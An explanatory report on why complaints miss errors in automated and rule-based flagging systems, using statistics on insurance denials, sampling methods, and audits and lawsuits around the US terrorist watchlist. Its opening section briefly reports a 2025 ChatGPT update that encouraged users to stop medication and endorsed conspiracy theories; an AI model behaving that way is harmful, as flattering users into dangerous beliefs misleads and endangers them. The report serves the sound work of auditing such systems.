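# Detecting AI failures when affected people cannot observe or contest outcomes

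## Why complaints miss errors that people cannot see

Public agencies and companies use automated systems to decide whom to search, investigate, refuse or pay. Some are trained AI models, but many are older and simpler, such as a fixed list of rules or a program that compares the names in two databases. All of them produce flags, which mark a person or case for adverse treatment or further checks. A false positive is a person or case that the system flags but should not have, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not.

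AI errors usually come to light because somebody notices and objects. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the chatbot encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts the episode and points out that the response depended heavily on the fault being widespread and easy to show in a post. A failure that affects only a small group of users and looks unremarkable in a screenshot may never draw enough complaints for anyone to act. Complaints are even less likely to reveal errors in a secret list, because the people on it cannot see what was decided about them, whereas ChatGPT's users could read its answers.

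### The complaint chain

A complaint corrects an error only at the end of a series of steps. The person has to receive notice, meaning that someone tells them about the decision and its basis. They have to suspect that the decision is wrong, and then go to the trouble of complaining. There also has to be some form of redress, a procedure for reviewing and correcting the decision, and the reviewer has to agree with them. The number of errors found is therefore a product:

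errors found = people wrongly treated × chance of notice × chance of suspecting an error × chance of complaining × chance the complaint is upheld

Each chance applies only to the people who got through the step before. Take an invented example in which a system wrongly flags 1,000 people. Half of them receive notice, 40 percent of those suspect an error, one in ten of the suspicious complains, and half of the complaints succeed:

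1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10

The agency corrects ten errors and leaves 990 uncorrected. Its statistics show 20 complaints, ten of them upheld. An official who reads only those statistics cannot tell whether the agency made 1,000 errors, or made 100 and the victims were ten times as likely to complain.

If people have no chance of noticing errors, they will not complain, whether the system makes 1,000 errors or 100,000. An empty complaints file is therefore consistent with both a flawless system and a disastrous one whose errors nobody can see. Simpler forms and fairer reviewers do not help, because they only matter once someone has noticed an error.

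US health insurance provides rough real-world values for the later steps, in a setting where patients or their doctors do hear about the decision. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. Its insurers require doctors to ask permission before many treatments, a step called prior authorization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, counts 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in full or in part that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of those at least in part, or about 9 percent of all refusals. *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, summarizes newer figures for 2025, which put the overturned share of appealed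 refusals at 67 percent, with appeals still rare.

Appeals are even rarer on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports roughly 263,000 appeals out of about 85 million denied in-network claims, or 0.3 percent. Insurers upheld their decision in 66 percent of the appeals. In a 2023 survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

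These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. Most may have been right, and a provider can sometimes file a new claim instead of appealing. Finding the wrong ones requires checking refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Physicians and coding specialists reviewed a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. An estimated 13.3 percent of the refused prior authorization requests, or 1,631 in that week, met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed about 343 of these refusals within three months, mostly after an appeal, and let about 1,288 stand. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that someone appealed, so the ones left standing were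 all refusals that nobody had appealed.

### Four kinds of invisibility

People on a secret list, such as the US terrorist watchlist, are not notified, and those who have never heard of the list cannot contest their listing. If the agency will neither confirm nor deny a listing, even people who suspect they are on the list cannot be sure.

In other cases, people can see the harm but not its cause. A family's benefit might stop, for example, without anyone mentioning the computer match behind it. The family knows that something went wrong but has little reason to suspect an error, or complains about the wrong thing. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about discrimination in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*: people may not know that their treatment was wrong until they can compare it with what happened to others. In one case from the inspector general's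 sample, an insurer refused a $108 claim for physical therapy because its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number, which made an in-network provider appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered this programming fault in its system only after the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

Errors are even harder for people to notice when they are never offered a benefit. Suppose a city uses software to choose which households receive a letter about a heating grant. A household that the software wrongly skips gets no letter and no refusal, so it has no reason to think that anyone made a decision.

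Finally, there is almost no chance of a complaint when the victim is dead or lives in a war zone with no office to write to, even though surviving victims or neighbors may know exactly what happened. Relatives, journalists and aid organizations sometimes complain on victims' behalf. The number of known errors then depends partly on where these people can travel and whom they can interview.

Silence can also inflate an agency's hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which investigation confirms a problem. This happens under a non-response rule, which treats failure to answer a letter as confirmation of the flag. For example, an agency might write to 100 people, all of them wrongly flagged. Sixty reply and clear themselves. The other 40 have moved house or never open the letter, so the agency records them as confirmed cases and calculates a hit rate of 40 percent, when the true figure is zero.

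Some insurers in the inspector general's sample followed a similar practice with doctors. One asked for the results of an earlier X-ray and CT scan of a 68-year-old smoker with a history of lung nodules. When it received nothing within a week, it refused a new chest scan, and the refusal still stood three months later. The reviewing physicians concluded that the file already held enough evidence to justify the scan.

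### The error rate among complainants

The overturn rate on appeal can be much higher than the error rate across all refusals. In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than eight in ten of the refusals appealed to them, by KFF's count. In the random sample from June of that year, 13 percent of all refusals were wrong, so applying the appeals figure to every refusal would have overstated the problem about sixfold. One likely reason for the gap is that doctors appeal the cases they expect to win. KFF also notes that some original requests may have lacked the required documents, in which case the refusal could have been correct given what was submitted.

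The success rate of complaints can also understate the error rate. If an agency hides its list, many of the people who complain are guessing, and some of them were never on it. Reviewers will reject those complaints. The low success rate will look reassuring even if many people on the list do not belong there.

Even a very high overturn rate reveals little about the refusals that nobody appeals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from an illness, injury or surgery. In June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and insurers overturned 95 percent of those. If every overturned refusal counts as an error, at least 17 percent of all refusals were wrong (0.18 × 0.95). If all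 the refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, the figure would be 99 percent, and appeals data alone cannot show where in that range the true figure lies.

Analysts can learn more from reports if they make an assumption about who files them. Dai and colleagues compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. Suppose a group files β times its expected share of reports and, for the same amount of harm, reports at most b times as often as the population as a whole. Its true rate of harm is then at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, that is at least 1.4 times the average. The weak point is b, because analysts cannot estimate reporting rates directly from the reports. If a group's members never receive notice, they file no reports, and the method has no data on them.

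*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts in public tallies of AI incidents cannot show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used, and that most AI deployments worldwide are not covered by any incident reporting framework.

### Selective labels

Organizations with good records have a similar gap, because they learn what happened only in the cases they chose to act on. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates it with a small-loans company. The company recorded repayment for the loans its officers approved, but applicants they turned down had no loan, so there was no repayment to record.

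| Decision | Applicant would have repaid | Applicant would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approved | Repayment on record | Default on record: a visible error |
| Loan refused | Nothing on record: a hidden error | Nothing on record |

The lender can count the bad loans it made, but it cannot count the refused applicants who would have repaid. As D'Amour observes, the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the hidden ones harm the applicant. The missing outcomes also limit any test of a replacement system. Suppose an AI model would approve a group that the loan officers refused, and this group makes up 10 percent of all applicants. Anywhere from none to all of them might repay, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference between the model's error rate and the officers' could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide.

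Bail decisions have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime.

Fraud records lack information about people whom nobody investigated. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats every case without a confirmed finding as unlabeled, since an auditor may never have opened it, or may have opened it and missed the fraud. If a share p of cases is fraudulent and a share η of the fraud goes unrecorded, the records will show fraud in (1 − η)p of cases. Records with 5 percent confirmed fraud are therefore as consistent with a true rate of 10 percent and half the fraud missed as with a true rate of 5 percent and none missed.

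More data of the same kind may not help. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) note in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest, so the model's errors about low-scoring claims go uncorrected. Their simulations suggest that a model trained this way can fail to reach the right estimates however many claims it learns from. The model did reach them when the insurer picked claims at random, with a higher chance of selection for more suspicious claims. Giving every claim the same chance would also correct the model, but it would catch little fraud because most claims are honest.

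An audit that checks only flagged cases can make a system look better than it is. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines job postings labeled by AI. About 95 percent of the flags were correct, but errors among the postings the AI did not flag made a statistical estimate based on the labels nearly 40 percent too low.

### What a sample can establish

An auditor can avoid depending on complaints or on the system's own scores by choosing cases independently of both. If the cases are drawn by chance (a random sample), the auditor can estimate the error rate across all cases with a known margin of error. A judgmental sample, made up of cases the auditor picked, perhaps because they looked suspicious, often reveals more errors per file but can't be used to estimate the overall rate. The HHS Office of Inspector General drew a random sample to estimate the rate of wrong refusals. It then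 advised Medicare's administrators to consider targeting the kinds of treatment with a history of wrong refusals, because a targeted sample is more likely to find errors.

Auditors draw each sample from a sampling frame, the full list of cases they could select. The inspector general's frame held 282,830 refusals. If a doctor never requested a treatment because they expected a refusal, that treatment was not on the list, so even a larger sample could not have included it.

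For a simple random sample of n cases with an error rate p, the 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The inspector general's reviewers assessed 247 prior authorization refusals and estimated a rate of 13.3 percent. The formula gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points, for a range of 9.1 to 17.5 percent. The published range is wider, from 8.9 to 19.3 percent, because the sample included a much larger share of refusals from small insurers than from large ones, and correcting for that reduces precision. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it requires four times as many cases. The total number of decisions has little effect on the margin unless the sample includes a large share of them.

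When a sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, so it can't be used. The rule of three covers that case. If n random cases contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This is because, at an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If 300 random cases contain no errors, the rate is therefore below about 1 percent at that confidence level, but a system that makes a million decisions could still make almost 10,000 errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* uses the rule to plan a second round of checks. If the plan instead assumed a rate of zero for every group whose first sample had no errors, it would direct the new checks away from groups whose error rate is still unknown.

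An auditor needs to review about 30,000 randomly chosen cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error of a type that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

| Random cases checked | Margin if 10% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong | Chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% | 1% |
| 300 | ±3.4 points | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% | 10% |
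| 30,000 | ±0.3 points | 0.01% | 95% |

Few auditors can have specialists read 30,000 files, so random samples work better for common errors than for rare, serious ones. Sampling also depends on a reviewer who can recognize an error. The inspector general's physicians worked from records the insurers supplied and could not verify whether anything was missing. When the file itself is wrong, for instance because it describes a different person with the same name, a reviewer who sees only the file will probably count the case as correct.

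## The US terrorist watchlist: what audits found and what complaints found

The US terrorist watchlist is a government database of people whom officials know or suspect to be involved in terrorism, along with some of their associates. The government created it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to replace at least a dozen separate lists. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, maintains the list. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, put the list at about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons (citizens, nationals or permanent residents).

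Auditors with access to the records have checked parts of the list, so their findings can be compared with the errors that complaints revealed.

### How a person gets onto the list

Officials decide who goes on the list, and software then looks for those people among travelers, visa applicants and drivers at traffic stops. An intelligence or law enforcement agency first nominates someone. FBI analysts review nominations that concern domestic terrorism, analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center review those that concern international terrorism, and the screening center makes the final decision.

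Most nominations must meet a test called reasonable suspicion. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets it out. Officials must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaged in terrorism, has engaged in it or intends to, and preparing or aiding an attack also counts. The list has several parts, with different criteria and consequences:

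| Part of the list | Who belongs on it | Examples of consequences for US persons |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the test and also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of committing another violent act of terrorism that they are capable of | No boarding of flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | People who meet the test and some further, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, possibly an air marshal on the flight |
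| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the test but not the Selectee criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the test but not the No Fly or Selectee criteria | For permanent residents, possible refusal of citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | People with a connection to a suspect who do not meet the test themselves | Possible loss of travel benefits such as faster airport screening |

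Critics consider the test too weak. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* (2025) objects that officials can nominate someone who might meet the criteria even if that person probably does not. They can also rely on race, religion or national origin, as long as it is not the only basis. An innocent person can therefore be listed without any violation of the rules. Auditors can check whether a record is accurate and meets the criteria, but neither check shows how many listed people are dangerous.

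The automated part of the system compares names, birth dates and other details with the records. In 2007 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported that agencies were screening about 270 million people a month. When a name seems to match, the officer phones the screening center, where staff work out whether the traveler is the person in the record. Between December 2003 and May 2007 the center logged more than 99,000 of these encounters. Staff confirmed the match in 53.4 percent of them, ruled it out in 43.4 percent and passed the remaining 3.2 percent to the FBI. The error rate has changed little since then. According to Just Security, the Oversight Board's report found that 40 percent of potential matches turn out to be wrong.

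The government can count these mistaken matches because staff check each match, usually while the officer waits. They do not check whether the person in the record belongs on the list.

### Why the government neither confirms nor denies a listing

US policy is generally to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist. The FBI instructs police officers not to reveal a listing during a traffic stop, and agencies can refuse to confirm or deny one in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. According to GAO, the government withholds this information because disclosure could expose the sources and methods behind an investigation. A suspect who learned of the listing might change their behavior, avoid detection or destroy evidence.

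People who have trouble while traveling can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). If the trouble seems to involve the watchlist, the program sends the case to the screening center, which reviews the record. The reply may state that the government has made any necessary changes, and may include a number to enter when booking flights, which helps prevent mistaken matches. It normally does not reveal whether the person was on the list, so someone whose complaint led to a correction may never find out that there was an error.

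The main exception covers US persons whom an airline turns away because they are on the No Fly List. They can ask the program to confirm their status and, where possible, give reasons, and they can then submit evidence in reply. Lawsuits such as those of Rahinah Ibrahim and Yonas Fikre have also made a few listings public.

Even this form of redress covers only travel. Just Security points out that people on the list have reported other harms, including frozen bank accounts, that they cannot use the program to address. Many travelers also cannot tell what caused their trouble, because airports select some passengers for extra screening at random, and a criminal record or an immigration violation can have the same effect as a listing.

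### Three measurements from 2007

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) is unusual because readers can use it to compare three ways of finding errors: testing a sample of records, reviewing a whole list, and waiting for complaints.

The auditors first tested 105 records that had already gone through the screening center's routine quality checks. They found errors or inconsistencies in about 40 of them (38 percent). In 35 records, identifying details differed between the watchlist and another agency's database. Seven records had not reached all the screening systems that should have received them, and five contained the wrong instructions to officers for handling the person. Some records had more than one of these faults.

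Most of the errors were therefore inconsistencies in the data. A wrong birth date can cause an officer to stop the wrong traveler or let a suspect through, but it does not mean that the person in the record is innocent.

The 38 percent figure also does not describe the whole watchlist. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that it chose the records for testing by judgment, not at random. Its tests covered 51 records in which the center's own staff had already identified quality problems, although the published breakdown does not show how many of these were among the 105. The sample therefore cannot support an estimate for all 724,442 records on the list in April 2007, of which 38 percent would be about 275,000.

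The sample does show that the center's quality checks were unreliable. Some analysts read all the documents behind a record, while others relied on a summary, and nobody regularly reviewed their work. The center told the auditors it had reviewed more than 670,000 records in about a year. The auditors replied that this total could count the same record several times, and that it included reviews that had missed errors.

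The center did much better when it reviewed every record on the No Fly List. It used guidance on applying the list's criteria that a committee of the White House's Homeland Security Council had issued in July 2006. The list held 71,872 records when the review began and 34,230 when it ended in January 2007. The reviewers recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. Together these made up 27,498 records, or 38 percent of the starting number. The rest of the drop came from routine additions and removals during the review.

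The No Fly List shrank by more than half, but most of the removed records went to the Selectee List, which still brings extra screening, and the other 5,086 could have stayed elsewhere on the watchlist. The reduction therefore does not show that half the people on the list were innocent, though those moved to the Selectee List can board a plane again. The inspector general's staff tested 15 of the reviewed records and found no inaccuracies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the 15 had been a random sample, zero errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 18 percent.

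The center received 438 watchlist complaints between January 2005 and February 2007, about one for every 1,650 records on the list. It closed 388 of them and concluded that 45 percent of the watchlist records involved needed to be changed or deleted. If each closed complaint had involved one record, complaints would have led to about 175 corrections in 26 months. The review of the No Fly List produced more than 150 times as many changes in about six months.

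The 45 percent figure combines deletions with changes that may have been minor, and it covers only records that drew a complaint. The center also said some of the corrections may have coincided with updates already under way.

Few of the people whom officers mistook for someone on the list seem to have complained either. The encounter figures imply about 43,000 mistaken matches by May 2007, so even if all 438 complaints came from these travelers, there was only about one complaint for every hundred mistakes. Many of the stops were probably short, and some travelers may not have noticed anything unusual.

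The auditors examined 20 complaint files, again chosen by judgment, and found that the center had followed its procedures and reached an appropriate result in every one. The reviews were slow, taking 67 days on average. There were few corrections mainly because few people complained.

### The 35 percent figure from 2009

In May 2009 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published another audit, on how the FBI nominates people to the watchlist and removes them from it. According to Newsday's summary, about 35 percent of the entries in a list of 68,669 suspected terrorist identities involved cases that the FBI had not classified as related to terrorism. The American Civil Liberties Union presented this as the watchlist's error rate in a press release, *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* (2009).

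The 35 percent figure describes the label on the FBI case behind each entry, so it does not show that a third of the people on the list were innocent. One of the audit's aims was to examine nominations of people not linked to a case with a current terrorism designation. A case could lack this designation because the FBI had filed it under a terrorism code it no longer used, or because the investigation concerned a different crime. The 35 percent could therefore include real suspects with outdated paperwork, people whom the FBI should have removed years earlier, and people who had never belonged on the list.

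It also covers only a small part of the watchlist, which the ACLU put at 1.1 million names in December 2008. The 68,669 identities were about 6 percent of that total, and the roughly 24,000 with outdated or unrelated cases were about 2 percent.

According to the ACLU, the auditors looked more closely at some of the 24,000 outdated records and found that most did not belong on the watchlist. If that were true of all 24,000, at least 12,000 people would have been listed without good reason. The Charity & Security Network (2009), which represents nonprofits affected by counterterrorism rules, drew attention to more than 50,000 records that gave no explanation for the listing. A reviewer cannot tell whether such a listing is right without first finding out why someone made it.

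The auditors also sampled FBI investigations and found errors in both directions. Courthouse News quotes their finding that in 32 of 216 terrorism investigations, or 15 percent, the FBI failed to nominate 35 people its own policy required it to nominate. In 8 percent of the closed cases, it failed to remove someone. Complaints could have revealed some of the failures to remove people, but not the missing nominations, because nobody complains about being left off a watchlist. The auditors found these false negatives because they started from the FBI's case files instead of the watchlist.

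### Why recent complaint figures differ

Two recent counts of complaints seem to contradict each other. The Oversight Board reported that 370 people who complained in 2022 believed they were on the watchlist, but only nine were. GAO found that 289 of the roughly 20,000 inquiries US persons sent to DHS TRIP between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023 were related to the watchlist.

The difference comes from how each group was selected. The Board started with what people believed and reported how many were right. GAO started with the government's records and counted every complainant who was on the list or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it, whatever they had written in their complaint. Of GAO's 289 cases, 171 led to no change in status, 88 to removal from the watchlist and nine to a lower level of listing. The other 21 involved people whom officials had mistaken for someone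 else. Excluding them leaves 268, which matches the number of Americans on the list who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, according to another Board figure reported by Just Security.

The counts suggest that people are very bad at guessing whether they are on the list. Of the 370 who thought they were, 361 were wrong. People who were on the list filed about 150 complaints a year, many times the nine correct guesses in 2022. If the two counts cover similar groups, most of the listed people who complained did not say they suspected a listing, but reported extra screening, a refused application for faster border checks, or some other problem they could see.

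About a third of the 268 came off the list, but a removal does not always mean the original listing was a mistake. GAO gives three possible reasons: the information against the person turned out to be wrong, an innocent traveler's details had ended up in a suspect's record, or the person's circumstances had changed, for example because they had cut ties with a suspect. The published figures do not break down removals by reason.

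If the list held about 6,000 Americans throughout the period, the 268 were fewer than one in twenty of them. The share who should have been removed could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 percent, if the 88 removals were the only ones needed, to 97 percent, if everyone who did not complain should also have been removed.

### The Board's disagreement over notice

A majority of the Oversight Board wanted to extend notice to Americans on the Selectee List who had repeatedly been sent for extra screening and had filed a complaint. The government would confirm that they were listed. The Board also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence on behalf of their clients. One member, Travis LeBlanc, wanted to offer redress to citizens of other countries, such as close allies. Beth Williams dissented from the notice proposal. She was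 the Board's only remaining member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

The argument for telling people they are listed is that they cannot answer an accusation they have not heard. A traveler who knew about the listing could show that an old association had ended, or that the record described someone else with the same name. The government already confirms some No Fly listings, so it seems odd to be more secretive about the Selectee List, which is for people it considers less dangerous.

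The argument against notice relies on the government's reasons for secrecy, which are stronger here than for the No Fly List. Someone an airline refuses to carry already has a strong hint that they are listed, but extra screening has many innocent explanations, so official confirmation would tell a suspect something new. A terrorist group could send several members through airports, have them complain, and learn which of them the government was watching. Even a refusal to confirm would reveal something if the government always confirmed the listings of travelers who met the conditions.

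During the period that GAO studied, nine US persons asked for more information about their No Fly List status. The government lowered one person's status, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. These numbers are too small to show how many errors notifying people of their status would reveal, or whether doing so has harmed any investigation.

### Reviews that do not wait for complaints

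Some reviews can find errors without revealing who is listed. The Terrorist Screening Center already reviewed records after an encounter if its staff noticed a discrepancy. In 2007 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General suggested programming the center's encounter-tracking system to order a full review of any record that had come up a certain number of times, even if staff had noticed no discrepancy.

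This approach would focus on the records that cause the most trouble, including those that repeatedly match the wrong person, and it would not require the government to disclose anything. But it would miss people who rarely travel or have stopped traveling because of earlier problems, and it could not measure the overall error rate. The center agreed with all 18 of the audit's recommendations, but in 2025 the Oversight Board was still asking for a more proactive review of the Americans on the list.

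The screening center is supposed to review US persons' records twice a year. In a nonpublic report in March 2025, GAO recommended that the center set up a way to monitor whether it was meeting its deadlines. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons every year. By August 2025, agencies had carried out neither of these recommendations and only one of the report's 24.

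H.R. 4971, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require random audits of the watchlist. Unlike the 2007 test of 105 records, a random audit could produce an error rate for the whole list. It would need a separate sample of US persons, because 1,000 records drawn at random from a list of 1.1 million would include only about five US persons. Reviewers would have to check the evidence behind each nomination, since a record can match every database and still rest on a false accusation.

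Some faults can be found by searching the whole database, without judging any individual case. The 2007 auditors looked for duplicates and found 6,262 records that shared their main identifying details with at least one other record. At least 20 percent of these had discrepancies. One person had two records, only one of which warned officers that he was armed and dangerous. The center's staff had found 2,682 records that were not reaching any screening system. On inspection, 2,118 of them should not have been on the watchlist. Complaints could not have revealed these records, because a record that no screening system receives cannot get anyone stopped.

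CalGang is a database that California police agencies use to share information about suspected gang members. Like the watchlist, it depends on officials' judgments about whom to include. In a 2016 audit, the California State Auditor searched the whole database and examined the entries for a sample of 100 people. The police could not adequately support the inclusion of 13 of them. Reviewing these entries was a more direct test of wrongful listing than the inspector general's check of 105 watchlist records, which mostly found mismatched data. California law already required police to notify minors and their parents before adding a minor to the database, but two agencies had failed to give proper notice in more than 70 percent of the 129 juvenile records the auditors reviewed.

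The auditors also searched CalGang for entries that could not be true. They found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them. For 28 of them, police had recorded an admission of gang membership. Most likely, someone typed the wrong dates. With about 150,000 people in the database, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 3 percent chance of including any of these entries. The search found all 42, but it would have missed a wrong birth date that gave a plausible age.

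## Lawsuits over the No Fly List

Officials can choose how to reply to people who complain about a watchlist, but in a lawsuit a judge can order them to hand over records and answer questions under oath. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, learned through her lawsuit that police had handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. Her lawyers got the full explanation in September 2013.

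### The form that put Rahinah Ibrahim on the list

After a five-day trial, William Alsup, a federal trial judge in northern California, reconstructed how an FBI agent had mistakenly nominated Ibrahim to the No Fly List (*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, 2014). In November 2004, Agent Kevin Kelley filled out a nomination form that named six lists. He was supposed to tick the lists she should not go on. He wanted her on four of them, including the Selectee List and the lookout list that visa officers use, but not on the No Fly List. He ticked those four and left the other two blank, which nominated her to the No Fly List and a border inspection list instead.

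Airline staff found Rahinah Ibrahim's name on the No Fly List when she checked in for a flight to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police held her for about two hours. Around the same time, the Terrorist Screening Center decided that she should not have been on the list and removed her. She flew the next day.

Her name stayed in other databases, and over the next few years officials repeatedly changed her status:

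| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Off the No Fly List, but still on the watchlist, the Selectee List and the visa lookout list. The State Department revokes her student visa. |
| December 2005 | Off the Selectee List, but added to lists shared with Canada and Australia |
| September 2006 | Off the watchlist |
| March 2007 | Back on the watchlist |
| May 2007 | Off again |
| October 2009 | Back on, under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion test |

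Watchlist entries go to separate databases at other agencies, and deleting an entry from the watchlist did not automatically delete the copies. Alsup therefore doubted that officials had traced every effect of Kelley's mistake.

It is unclear how much of Ibrahim's later trouble came from Kelley checking the wrong boxes on the form. The State Department revoked her visa along with a stack of others that, an official wrote, contained "virtually no derogatory information." Officials had no time to call the FBI agent behind each case, so they treated the existence of an investigation as reason enough. Kelley had meant to put her on the visa lookout list, so she might have lost the visa even if he had filled in the form correctly. Alsup also read the secret information behind a 2009 visa refusal. It was unrelated to Kelley's mistake and, if accurate, justified the refusal. The government conceded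 that Ibrahim had never been a threat, but some of the grounds in the visa law apply to people who are not dangerous themselves.

### Eight years in court

Ibrahim had complained to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in March 2005. Almost a year later, after she had sued, the TSA replied that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, without saying whether any did.

For its first six years, the lawsuit was mostly about whether a court could hear it. Alsup dismissed her claims against the federal government in 2006, because he thought they belonged in an appeals court, and again in 2009, because she had left the country. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the case both times.

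The next dispute was over evidence, and the government relied on the state secrets privilege. Howe explains in *Government can invoke state secrets privilege in lawsuit alleging unlawful surveillance* that the privilege lets the government withhold information from a lawsuit when disclosure would compromise national security. A judge first checks that the government has claimed the privilege properly, then decides independently whether the information qualifies, and finally decides whether the case can continue without it. If not, the judge may dismiss the case even if the plaintiff is right.

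Alsup upheld the privilege for nearly all the classified documents, but rejected most of the government's other secrecy claims over unclassified ones. The government had promised not to rely on anything it withheld, but weeks before the trial it argued that he should dismiss the case because the central evidence was secret. He refused and held the trial without any classified evidence, though he had to send the press and public out of the courtroom at least ten times.

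Alsup accepted much of the government's case for secrecy. He agreed that telling people in advance that they were on a watchlist would help terrorists plan attacks. Officials could therefore keep a listing secret until they took concrete action that a court could review, such as refusing to let the person board a plane. After that, the person was entitled to some remedy. In Ibrahim's case, the remedy would expose a clerical error but no source or method. The Department of Homeland Security had also told her in 2005 that she was off the No Fly List, so confirming it would reveal nothing new.

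He ordered the government to search all its watchlists, remove or correct every trace of the 2004 mistake, and certify under oath that it had done so. He left open what the government should disclose when a listing rests on real intelligence. He suggested that a general summary might be enough, or that agents could interview the person about the government's concerns without revealing the details, though even that might sometimes reveal too much.

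Ibrahim's lawyers worked without pay and asked the government for about $3.6 million in fees and $294,000 in expenses. Alsup awarded about $455,000 in total. The Ninth Circuit overturned that award in 2019, finding that the government had no reasonable basis for defending the listing. The Department of Justice reprinted the opinion with its request for Supreme Court review. According to *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020), published by Papers, Please!, a site that campaigns against travel restrictions, the government eventually settled for an undisclosed sum, and the case closed in December 2020, almost 15 years after it began, with Ibrahim still barred from the United States.

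### Checks that could have found the mistake sooner

If the screening center had sent Kelley the names of the lists he had chosen and asked him to confirm them, he would probably have spotted the mistake at once. The Ninth Circuit mentioned the lack of cross-checking and the confusing form among the possible causes of the error. The form would also have been safer if agents had ticked the lists they wanted, because under the existing rules an agent who ticked nothing nominated the person to every appropriate list.

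Staff might also have caught the error by searching the database for foreigners who were banned from planes but missing from the list that warns visa officers, then asking the nominating agents about each one. It makes little sense to ban a foreign student from flying as a potential attacker but leave her off that list.

The best opportunity to catch the mistake came in January 2005, when the center removed Ibrahim from the No Fly List. If the center had called Kelley, it would have learned that he had misread the form, and it could then have checked his other nominations and those of his colleagues. Alsup does not mention any such check in his findings.

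Notifying Ibrahim would have been less useful for finding the cause. She could have protested that she was not a terrorist, but she had no way of knowing about the form. A reviewer who read only the form would also have had trouble finding the mistake, because the ticks looked deliberate. Only Kelley could say that they were not what he intended.

None of these checks would have settled whether Kelley should have nominated her to any list. Neither court determined why she had come to the FBI's attention, or whether her religion played a part.

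### Latif v. Holder and the right to reasons

Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents brought a broader challenge, *Latif v. Holder*, in Oregon in 2010. They had all been unable to board flights, and the government would not tell them whether they were on the No Fly List or why. In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled that the redress program violated their right to due process, because people cannot correct an error without knowing the government's reasons for listing them. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

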